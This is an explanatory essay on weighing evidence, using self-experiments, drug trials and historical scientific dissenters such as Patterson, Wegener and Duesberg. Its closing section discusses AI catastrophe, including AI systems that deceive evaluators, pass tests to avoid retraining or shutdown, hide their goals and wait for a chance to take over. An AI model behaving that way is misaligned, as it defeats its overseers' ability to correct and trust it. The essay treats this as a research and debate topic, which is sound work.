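Bad spells and natural recovery can still affect the scores, but they are as likely to favour the placebo as the turmeric, so if turmeric does nothing, it has an even chance of winning each pair. Suppose it has an 85% chance if it works. Winning all six pairs would then be 24 times as likely if turmeric works as if it does nothing, and winning five would be about 4 times as likely. If he started with a credence of 0.2 that turmeric works, six wins would raise it to 0.86 and five would raise it to 0.52.

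The method is less reliable if the man can taste the turmeric, because he will know which weeks are which, or if its effects last for a month, because they will carry over into the placebo weeks. Yudkowsky could have alternated bright and dim fortnights on a fixed schedule to guard against regression to the mean, but his wife would still have known which treatment she was getting from the brightness of the room.

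### What the statin patients felt

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Most people who start taking them stop, usually because of side effects such as aching muscles. But trials involving more than 80,000 people found no more of these symptoms with statins than with a placebo. Patients often seemed to have good evidence against the trials, because they felt ill soon after starting the tablets and better soon after stopping.

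Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) tested this evidence in the SAMSON trial, reported in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*. They recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month of the year. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. A computer-generated list set the order, and neither the patients nor the staff running the trial knew which tablets were which. Patients used a phone to score their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day, and could stop the month's tablets if the symptoms became unbearable.

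| Type of month | Average symptom score | Months in which patients stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | Not applicable |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 17% |
| Statin | 16.3 | 22% |

The patients were right that the tablets made them feel worse. But placebo tablets increased symptoms about 90% as much as statin tablets did, and the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance. Without the empty bottles, the researchers could not have distinguished a nocebo effect from aches the patients would have had anyway.

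Quick relief after stopping the tablets didn't show that the statin had caused the symptoms, though it had seemed like good evidence to patients. Symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when patients stopped a statin and 60% of those when they stopped a placebo. Many doctors had made the same mistake as their patients. Guidelines in North America, Europe and the UK recommended stopping and restarting the tablets to see whether the symptoms changed, which can't separate the effects of the drug from those of taking a tablet.

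Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate the nocebo share separately for each patient, but this failed because some patients had fewer symptoms on statins than with no tablets. They pooled the results instead. The change affects the 90% figure but not the average scores in the table. Those averages could still hide a few people who react to the drug itself. The trial used only one statin at one dose, and left out anyone whose symptoms took longer than two weeks to appear.

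A larger trial, StatinWISE, had a similar result. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* explains that the trial gave 200 patients a statin for three two-month periods and a placebo for three others. It compared their muscle symptoms in the last week of a month, which left time for earlier tablets to wear off.

Half of the SAMSON patients were back on statins six months after seeing their own results and discussing them with a doctor and nurse. Ten of those who restarted had found some of the trial's tablets intolerable. There was no comparison group, so some might have gone back anyway. But the patients had given up statins with no intention of restarting, and many had already tried several kinds.

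### Barry Marshall's stomach

A self-experiment can be much more convincing when its result doesn't depend on how the person feels. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of many patients with ulcers or gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Most specialists blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Sceptics could reply that the bacteria had settled in stomachs that were already inflamed.

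In 1984, after a colleague had examined his stomach and found it healthy, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. He was ill within about a week. A biopsy on the tenth day showed gastritis, but most of the inflammation had gone by the fourteenth.

This was strong evidence against the sceptics' explanation, because Marshall's stomach had been healthy before the infection and was very unlikely to become inflamed by chance in those ten days. Other doctors could also examine the tissue for themselves. But Marshall never developed an ulcer. His experiment supported the idea that the bacteria cause gastritis, but it provided little evidence about whether killing them would cure ulcers, which doctors needed to know before changing their treatment.

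Answering that question took trials with many patients. In 1988, Marshall and his colleagues reported a trial of 100 people with ulcers of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach. After healing, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer did. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, ulcers returned in 8% of patients given antibiotics and 86% of those given a placebo. Official American advice changed in 1994, when a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. This was ten years after Marshall had found gastritis in himself within ten days.

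He also risked a lasting infection. When Arthur Morris, a New Zealand researcher, swallowed the bacteria in a similar experiment, his infection took years to clear.

### Which questions suit a self-test

Self-testing works best for a long-lasting problem that stays fairly stable, such as back pain, eczema or poor sleep. The treatment should start working within days or weeks and wear off soon after the person stops, so that they can compare several periods with and without it. It should also be safe enough that a mistake does little harm. A cold is poorly suited to self-testing because it goes away within a week or two whatever the person takes.

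Preventive treatments are unsuitable for testing on oneself, even when their side effects are easy to test. A patient could find out within a year whether statins make his muscles ache, but could take them for life without learning whether they had prevented a heart attack or stroke. The SAMSON patients who took statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke had an average risk of about 24% over ten years. Suppose a statin cuts that to 18%. If a patient takes it for ten years and stays well, the likelihood ratio in favour of the drug is only 0.82/0.76, or about 1.08.

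Testing a treatment on oneself works even less well for cancer. A patient who takes a herbal extract after surgeons remove a tumour may feel well for years whether or not the extract does anything. If she takes it instead of having surgery, the tumour may spread too far to cure before she knows the extract has failed.

Testing a slow poison on oneself can even make it seem beneficial. A smoker learns within minutes that a cigarette calms him, and he can repeat the test twenty times a day. Cancer may take thirty years to appear, and until then he may feel well enough to think that his doctor was exaggerating.

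## Past dissenters whose questions took decades to settle

Leaded petrol misled drivers much as cigarettes mislead smokers. It made engines run more smoothly at once, but researchers took more than fifty years to show that the exhaust was harming children. A few scientists warned of this danger at the start, but the leading American authority on lead denied it for the next forty years.

To judge such a dissenter fairly, an outsider needs to know when the dissenter spoke up, what the experts believed and why, and what anyone could have checked early. The harm caused by the delay also matters, as does when decisive evidence came, meaning an observation that would settle the question for nearly everyone who disagreed about it.

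### Lead in petrol

In 1921 General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Soon after production began, at least 13 workers died and more than 300 became psychotic, according to Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard were among those who feared that exhaust fumes would harm the public too, but they had little data. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor working for the industry, promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed that it was dangerous. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, points out that this promise suited the industry whether or not leaded petrol was dangerous, because any harm would take a long time to prove and sales could continue in the meantime.

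A government committee studied the question for about eight months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer experience might reveal slower, less obvious diseases, and it wanted the research to continue. Eight months was far too short to reveal damage that takes decades to appear, so its finding was very weak evidence of safety. The Public Health Service then left further research to the industry, which built Kehoe a laboratory and paid nearly all his salary. For decades, almost all new findings about lead came from him.

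Kehoe believed that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless in ordinary amounts, because he found it even in people he thought were unexposed. But neither of his comparison groups was free of contamination. The first worked in the same factory as the men who handled the compound, and the second, in a Mexican village, ate from dishes that contained lead.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead pollution while measuring lead to date the Earth. Lead from the air and from his chemicals kept getting into his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. This let him measure the lead in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and dated layers of Greenland ice. In a 1965 paper, he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. According to Caltech, the prevailing belief was that nature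 and industry contributed roughly equal amounts. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended that the journal print it so that readers could see how ignorant Patterson was. After Patterson refused research money from a lead company, he lost long-standing contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Patterson made two claims, and other scientists could check only one of them quickly. They could repeat his measurements of old ice, but they could not easily tell whether ordinary amounts of lead did any harm. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay about AI safety, uses leaded petrol as an example of a danger that no laboratory test could have revealed, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. This is true of the harm, but a clean enough laboratory could detect the lead contamination within months.

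Evidence of harm at ordinary levels came in 1979, when Needleman and his colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and behaved worse at school, though none had obvious lead poisoning. By 1990 he could combine twelve later studies that had similar findings, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. His admiring history of Patterson is therefore an ally's account. Researchers had few lightly exposed children to study. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, compared with an estimated preindustrial level of 0.016.

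American regulators had already required petrol stations to start selling unleaded fuel in 1974, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. A National Academy of Sciences report in 1972 had found no conclusive evidence that low levels of lead were harmful. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the Environmental Protection Agency did not rely on that report because several contributors had ties to the industry. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 in 1998.

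By then, Americans had burned more than six million tons of lead in their petrol. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the living US population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person.

### Drifting continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Fossils of the same land animals and plants lay on both sides of the Atlantic, and bands of rock that stopped at one coast resumed at the other. Most geologists thought the animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank. Wegener rightly objected that continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor and should not sink into it.

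The geologists also had a good objection. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon had moved the continents, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. The continents move along with the ocean floor, whereas Wegener thought they ploughed through it.

Wegener also thought he had a direct test. Surveyors had measured Greenland's longitude several times since 1823, and their figures implied that it was moving away from Europe at about 10 to 36 metres a year. The true rate is about two centimetres a year. His main idea was correct, but he had mistaken measurement errors for drift, so his most precise evidence was wrong by a factor of hundreds or more.

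Wegener died in Greenland in 1930, before there were instruments that could map the magnetism of the sea floor and provide decisive evidence. New rock forms at mid-ocean ridges and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. If the sea floor spreads outwards, the two sides of a ridge should have matching magnetic stripes. Geophysicists predicted this in 1963, and by 1966 ships had found clear examples. Within a few years, most geologists accepted that continents move. The delay held back the study of earthquakes and volcanoes, but it did far less harm than the delay over lead.

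### Spray cans and the ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1974. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly reacted with anything, which also made them seem harmless. Molina and Rowland realised that this stability would let the gases survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine, and each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life from that light.

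Scientists could check several steps in this argument long before they could measure ozone loss. In 1975 they sent up balloons and found CFCs in the stratosphere in roughly the predicted amounts. A National Academy of Sciences report supported the theory in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Other propellants and pump sprays were already on sale, so the ban was a fairly cheap precaution.

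But estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing, ranging from less than 5% to more than 15%. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this hole. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but they had expected a gradual loss around the world.

In September 1987, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole at the time, collecting the measurements that firmly linked it to chlorine. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous, and in 1988 it said it would stop. The gases last so long that scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until the 2060s.

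### The famine that did not come

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He was less isolated than Wegener or Patterson, because many scientists and officials shared his fears. Agricultural economists were generally more hopeful, since new seeds, fertiliser and irrigation were raising harvests. India's 1968 wheat harvest was about a third larger than its previous record.

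Famines in the 1970s killed millions of people, but not the hundreds of millions Paul Ehrlich had predicted in *The Population Bomb*. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) notes that the amount of food per person has risen since the 1980s. It also quotes Ehrlich as saying he would bet at even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Because he set deadlines, he was easier to refute than someone who predicts disaster "eventually". Yet he never accepted that he had been refuted, and in 2009 he and his wife, Anne, wrote that the book had been too optimistic.

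Fear of overpopulation itself did harm. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force. Indian officials had their own reasons, and nobody can say how much Ehrlich's book contributed. But Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help with compulsory sterilisation there, as Demsas (2026) recalls in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

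### A thousand dollars on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich was wrong about natural resources as well as food. He argued that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond by using less, recycling, looking for new supplies and inventing substitutes. In the long run, he thought, these responses bring the price back down. He offered to bet Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper, and let him choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

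In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bet Simon that $200 worth of each, $1,000 in all, would cost more in September 1990, after inflation. The losing side would pay the difference in price. Simon took the greater risk, because his losses had no limit, while the others could lose at most $1,000.

All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Newspaper columnists and textbooks have told the story ever since, often as proof that resources are not running out.

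Several researchers have since asked who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet in other decades. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would usually have won. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods, and the ten years to 2008 were his best. *Better lucky than good* (Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski, 2022) treated the bet as an investment and also concluded that Ehrlich should have been the favourite. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) quotes the results of their simulation. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, by two writers sympathetic to Simon, measured the metals' prices by how many hours a manual worker would need to work to buy them.

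| Analysis | How it measured prices | How often Simon would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for inflation, 99 ten-year periods | 38% |
| *Better lucky than good* | Simulated from past prices | 37% |
| Our World in Data | Adjusted for inflation, each metal separately, by decade | About half the time |
| Human Progress | In hours of work, 1900 to 2019 | 54% |
| Human Progress, without war years | In hours of work | 70% |

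The choice of decade mattered more than the choice of metals. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that Simon would also have won in the 1980s with a basket of 42 commodities, and again in the 1990s. Prices surged after 2000 as China industrialised. Tin fell so far in the 1980s partly because of the 1985 collapse of an international cartel that had been holding up its price. That collapse had little to do with how much tin was left in the ground.

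The later studies are not very strong evidence either. Kiel and colleagues' 99 periods overlap, so they contain only about 11 separate decades. If each man had an even chance in every decade, Ehrlich would win at least seven of the 11 more than a quarter of the time. Measuring prices in hours of work favours Simon because wages have risen so much. It shows that workers can afford more metal, but it does not show that metal has become easier to find.

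A single bet of this kind could only provide weak evidence. Suppose Simon had a 60% chance of winning each ten-year bet if his theory was right and a 40% chance if Ehrlich's was. A win would then multiply the odds in favour of Simon's theory by only 1.5. Because he would lose some bets even if he was right, moving the odds from 20 to 1 against his theory to 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 74 bets on average, or 740 years. The size of the fall in metal prices adds some evidence, because Ehrlich expected steep rises, but these prices often move that much for other reasons.

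The price record since 1900 is more informative than the bet. Our World in Data found that the five metals cost roughly the same after inflation as they did in 1900, though the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. This fits Simon's view much better than Ehrlich's. Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, reported the objection that prices reveal almost nothing about physical scarcity until a resource has nearly run out. That objection would apply even to a century of prices, and if it is right, Ehrlich should never have accepted prices as the test.

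Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Each man could keep his view of the future and choose measures likely to move in his favor. Neither bet would have tested the prediction about food that had made Ehrlich famous.

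### Peter Duesberg and HIV

Peter Duesberg had better credentials than any of the other dissenters. He was a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a leading expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless, and he later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug doctors used against the virus. He pointed out that HIV seemed to infect too few cells to do so much damage, and that nobody had met the traditional standard for proving that a microbe causes a disease, which includes infecting a healthy host and producing the disease.

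Most researchers already disagreed with Duesberg, because people who caught HIV from blood transfusions were developing AIDS whatever their way of life. Better evidence soon came from laboratory workers and dental patients infected by accident. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* explains that these cases, together with infected animals, answered his demand for proof. In *Mortality Before and After HIV Infection* (1995), Sarah Darby and colleagues compared British men with severe haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated clotting treatments. By the early 1990s, about 8 in 1,000 of the uninfected men were dying each year, compared with 81 in 1,000 of those with HIV. Drug use could not plausibly explain the gap. In 1996 doctors began combining drugs designed to block HIV, and a year later American deaths from AIDS had fallen by almost half.

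Duesberg did not change his mind. In 2000, as *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* recounts, he joined an advisory panel set up by South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki. Mbeki had already called AZT dangerous and questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government restricted a donated drug that could stop mothers from infecting their babies and obstructed international grants for treatment.

Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. For each year, they compared the share of patients who got treatment with the share the country could reasonably have treated. In 2005, for example, about 320,000 people died of AIDS. South Africa was treating 23% of those who needed it and could have treated 50%, so they attributed 27% of the deaths, or 86,400,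 to government policy. They also estimated that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because of the delay.

The estimated death toll depends heavily on what share of patients South Africa could have reached by 2005. It falls to about 227,000 if the country could have reached only 40%, and rises to about 503,000 if it could have reached 70%, roughly what neighbouring Namibia managed. The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead used the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy, as her comparison. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* gives her figure as 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007.

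Both figures may be somewhat high. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, found that models that ignore South Africa's death records tend to overestimate deaths from HIV. They estimate that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths by 2014 and that a prompt programme from 2004 could have prevented 2.20 million. The gap of 480,000 does not isolate the effect of Mbeki's policy, and some of it arose after he left office in 2008. Even if the true number was much lower, this would be the deadliest mistake by a dissenter's followers described here, and the people who died had not chosen to test his theory.

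| Dissenter | Stated | What most experts held, and why | What people could check early | Decisive evidence | Cost of delay or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener | 1912 | Continents don't move, because no known force could move them | Matching rocks and fossils | About 1966 | Slower progress in geology |
| Patterson | 1965, after others in 1925 | Ordinary lead levels are natural and safe, based on Kehoe's data | Lead in old ice | 1979 to 1990 | About 824 million IQ points over the whole period of use |
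| Molina and Rowland | 1974 | CFCs are harmless, because they hardly react | CFCs in the stratosphere | 1987 to 1988 | Decades of thinner ozone |
| Ehrlich | 1968 | Divided, but farm economists expected harvests to keep up | Yearly harvests | By 1980 | Support for forced sterilisation |
| Duesberg | 1987 | HIV causes AIDS, because infection comes first | Illness after transfusions | 1995 to 1997 | Perhaps 330,000 lives in South Africa |

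### Could an outsider have told?

Credentials would have misled a careful reader with no scientific training who looked into each dispute a few years after it began. Of these dissenters, only Duesberg was already a leading authority on the subject in dispute. Wegener studied the weather and Patterson studied rocks. Mbeki, an outsider choosing between scientists, could truthfully say that a distinguished virologist agreed with him.

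Confidence would not have shown who was right either. Kehoe was wrong about lead, yet he told a Senate hearing in 1966 that "I have more experience in this field than anyone else alive". Patterson, who was right, was just as blunt.

Both Patterson and Duesberg said that money had corrupted the experts. A reader could have distinguished the two cases by checking how many independent groups had produced the experts' evidence. Thousands of doctors believed that ordinary levels of lead were safe, but most of them relied on one laboratory, Kehoe's, which the lead industry paid for. Their agreement therefore added little to Kehoe's own opinion. The evidence on HIV came from hospitals, blood banks and laboratories in many countries, and an implausible number of them would have had to make separate mistakes for it to be wrong.

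She could also have asked which side was winning on the parts of the dispute that people could already check. Evidence from old ice favored Patterson, and balloon measurements favored Molina and Rowland. Harvests were going against Ehrlich by the early 1970s, and the evidence from transfusions went against Duesberg almost from the beginning. In 1970 she could have been fairly sure that industry had contaminated nearly everyone with lead, and she would have had good reason to suspect that it was doing harm. Wegener would have been much harder to judge. In 1930 the fossil evidence favored him, but his explanation of the forces that moved the continents was weak, and a reasonable person might have given him a one in three chance of being right.

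Early successes can mislead as well. In 1950 the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet that swept past the Earth in biblical times. He predicted that Venus would turn out to be hot and, soon afterwards, that Jupiter would give off radio waves. Astronomers confirmed both predictions, but his theory was wrong. He had given no figures, and other explanations accounted for the heat and the radio waves equally well, so his successes were barely more likely if his theory was right than if it was wrong.

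These signs also look more reliable than they are because the answers are now known. Three of the dissenters in the table were right and two were wrong. A yes-or-no feature assigned to them by coin toss would have a 1 in 16 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Someone who tried ten such features would have a 48% chance of finding at least one that did. The number of independent sources and the record on early checks are more credible than most features, because there are good reasons to expect them to matter in any dispute. But they don't deserve much trust until someone has tested them on disputes whose outcome was still unknown.

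### The dissenters nobody remembers

People who defend dissent often mention Wegener, or Marshall's work on ulcers, but rarely the many people who challenged the experts, turned out to be wrong and were forgotten. Suppose 1,000 people disagree with the experts on slow questions and 20 of them are right. If half of those who were right and 1% of those who were wrong become famous, there will be about ten of each. Someone who knows only the famous cases will think a dissenter has an even chance of being right, when the true figure is 2%.

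The correction is easy to calculate but hard to apply, because nobody knows how much more likely a vindicated dissenter is to be remembered than one who was wrong. Some dissenters who were right are forgotten too. Henderson and Hamilton were right about lead forty years before Patterson, but according to Environmental History, none of the lawyers in the 1974 court cases over leaded petrol knew about the fierce dispute of the 1920s. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ban the first of its kind, though it had reported on city and state bans sixty years earlier. Ehrlich, by contrast, stayed famous after his predictions failed, and when he died in 2026, a tribute in a leading scientific journal called him a visionary.

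A fair sample would have to be chosen before looking at how the dissents turned out. Researchers could take every minority statement in the reports of expert committees over some period, or every witness who contradicted the official view at a series of public hearings. They would need to record what most experts believed at the time and wait until most of the questions were settled. Judges who didn't know which side had been the minority could then decide who was right. The researchers would also have to count the questions that remained open and agree beforehand how to score someone like Wegener, who was right that continents move but wrong about the cause.

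In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals, including those the journals rejected. Papers that editors and reviewers rated poorly generally received fewer citations, but the journals had rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most. Unlike collections of stories about rejected geniuses, this sample includes the failures. However, citations measure attention rather than correctness, and most of the papers did not challenge an expert consensus.

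Vinay Prasad and colleagues came closer to counting how often challenges succeed. For *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), they read ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 40% of them, the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. In 38% it held up, and the rest were inconclusive. That is a good record for the doubters, but it probably overstates how often they are right, because researchers tend to test practices they already have reason to doubt and journal editors like surprising results. The count also covers only questions that a study could answer within a few years. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for questions like Wegener's, which were settled only after most of the people who argued about them had died.

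## Why decisive evidence on AI catastrophe may come too late

Most of the geologists who argued with Wegener died before the evidence settled whether continents move, but later geologists could still learn from it. If advanced AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn that the people who had warned about it were right.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to handle epidemics, car crashes and industrial accidents largely by trial and error, because even the worst of them left survivors who could do things differently. Bostrom argues that this cannot work for existential risks, since there would be no chance to learn from the error. People would have to foresee the danger and make the sacrifices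 needed to prevent it before it had ever happened.

An AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of human extinction or the death of a large share of humanity, might not be final. If half of humanity survived and regained control, the survivors would have decisive evidence and a chance to act on it. Bostrom's argument applies in full only to extinction and permanent loss of control.

In those cases the two sides could not settle their dispute with a bet, as Simon and Ehrlich did. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because a winning bet would never be paid. Optimists could win the argument only after people had built systems powerful enough to kill everyone and lived with them for a long time. If people never build such systems, neither side will find out who was right.

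Physicists faced a similar problem before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this directly without risking the catastrophe itself, so they relied on calculations based on physics they had already tested safely in other ways. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how a very capable AI would behave.

### How trial and error can break down

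Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that humanity will probably survive if this method works for alignment (making an AI system reliably do what people intend). He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on the ways the method could fail.

One reason decisive evidence may come too late is that an AI system's abilities could jump suddenly. If a system went from harmless to overwhelmingly capable in a single step, its designers would see no intermediate failures and would have to get the first powerful version right.

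An AI might also behave well only while doing so served its own goals. If those goals differed from its developers', it would have a reason to pass their tests, because they might otherwise retrain it or switch it off. If such a system always passed, a good result would be as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it would not be evidence of safety.

Training can hide faults even when the system isn't planning to hide them. Wentworth describes a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on his dashboard. They soon write programs that fail silently, which reduces the messages without helping customers. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, has the same flaw. People rate an AI system's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This encourages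 good answers, but also bad ones whose faults the raters miss, so the faults that remain tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting.

People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. It works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. Running the generator for longer would not have led anyone to ask this, just as drivers could not have discovered the harm from leaded petrol by checking how smoothly their engines ran.

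Asking another AI what to worry about helps only if people can check its answer. Suppose an AI warned a medieval lord that his enemy's strange powder would explode. The lord would know too little chemistry to judge the warning. To test it, he would have to mix explosives by following instructions from a machine he had no reason to trust.

Companies have always hidden faults, and Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this only because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone.

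His examples show how trial and error could fail, but they are weak evidence about how often it will. Even if every fatal outcome involved such a failure, failures might still be rare. For example, most house fire deaths could happen in homes with broken smoke alarms even if nearly all smoke alarms worked.

### The first system that could win

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who runs it, are much more certain of failure. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that humans will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

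*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers can survive their mistakes and learn from them only until an AI system becomes able to overpower humanity. After that, a single mistake could kill everyone, and developers will have to rely on earlier lessons without being able to check beforehand that they still hold. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a rocket, since engineers can test a great deal on the ground but can adjust much less after launch.

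The two periods also differ in what an AI system could gain by misbehaving. Suppose a shopkeeper has sent her clerk to the bank with a few hundred pounds every evening for a year, and he has never stolen any of it. One evening she will have to send him with a million pounds, and she won't be able to find him if he runs. She can't tell from his record whether he is honest, because a thief waiting for a larger sum would also have delivered the small ones.

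The larger the share of thieves who are patient, the less the clerk's clean record should reassure her. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 clerks are thieves. Ninety are impatient, and each has an 80% chance per year of getting caught stealing a small sum. The other ten wait. After one clean year, the chance that her clerk is a thief falls from 10% to 3%, and after many clean years it levels off at about 1%. But if 90 of the thieves are patient and only ten are impatient, the chance never falls below 9%.

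Yudkowsky had worried about this problem for years. In 2016 another researcher suggested they could at least agree that the difficulty of alignment was an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before failure became fatal. He wrote that the other researcher might expect more capable systems to outgrow the faults of simple ones, but that even if this was right, the world might end first.

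### What people could learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try. But he thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can already study small-scale versions of alignment failures, and he sees no reason why they could not study deception this way too.

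Christiano also doubts that a system could hide extraordinary abilities until it was ready to use them. Developers train AI systems to do impressive things, and this training should weed out systems that hold back. People would therefore have seen a system do something slightly less impressive before any system could invent a technology capable of overpowering humanity.

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on alignment at OpenAI, objects to the sharp line between before and after. He argues that AI abilities have grown quickly but continuously, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. He adds that people can use each generation of AI to strengthen their defences and study how to control the next. He would be surprised if an alignment technique worked one day and failed completely after one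 more short training run.

In Barak's view, AI systems will do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and may eventually run towns or whole countries. If they had goals of their own, they would have to hide them perfectly at every stage, even though they still made mistakes at everything else. He thinks it far more likely that people would see failures of growing size well before one that could kill everyone.

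A reply posted under Barak's essay objects that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. At some point a failure must kill the people who would have learned from it, and lessons from before that point have to work beyond it. Another commenter answers that any two situations differ in some way, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so the pessimists need to explain why this difference would make the lessons fail. The example of the clerk's million pounds offers one explanation, which is that the money gives a thief a reason to steal that he never had before.

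Impatient AI systems might give humanity a warning by trying to seize control and failing. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of succeeding today and expects its developers to replace it next month with one that has different goals. It may try anyway, and would probably fail. But if it expects its successor to share its goals and have a 90% chance of success, it would do better to wait.

Researchers would be worst off if AI systems learned to hide their goals reliably long before they could take over. People could then catch only the clumsier systems, which might differ in important ways from the ones that escaped notice. A shopkeeper would have the same difficulty if she tried to learn about patient thieves by studying the careless ones she had caught.

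Smaller disasters help only if people respond to them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries that AI might help people discover dangerous technologies. He says the best sceptical response is that people will meet smaller problems first and deal with them, as they did with the ozone hole. But this assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and even experts can be taken by surprise. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, told President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

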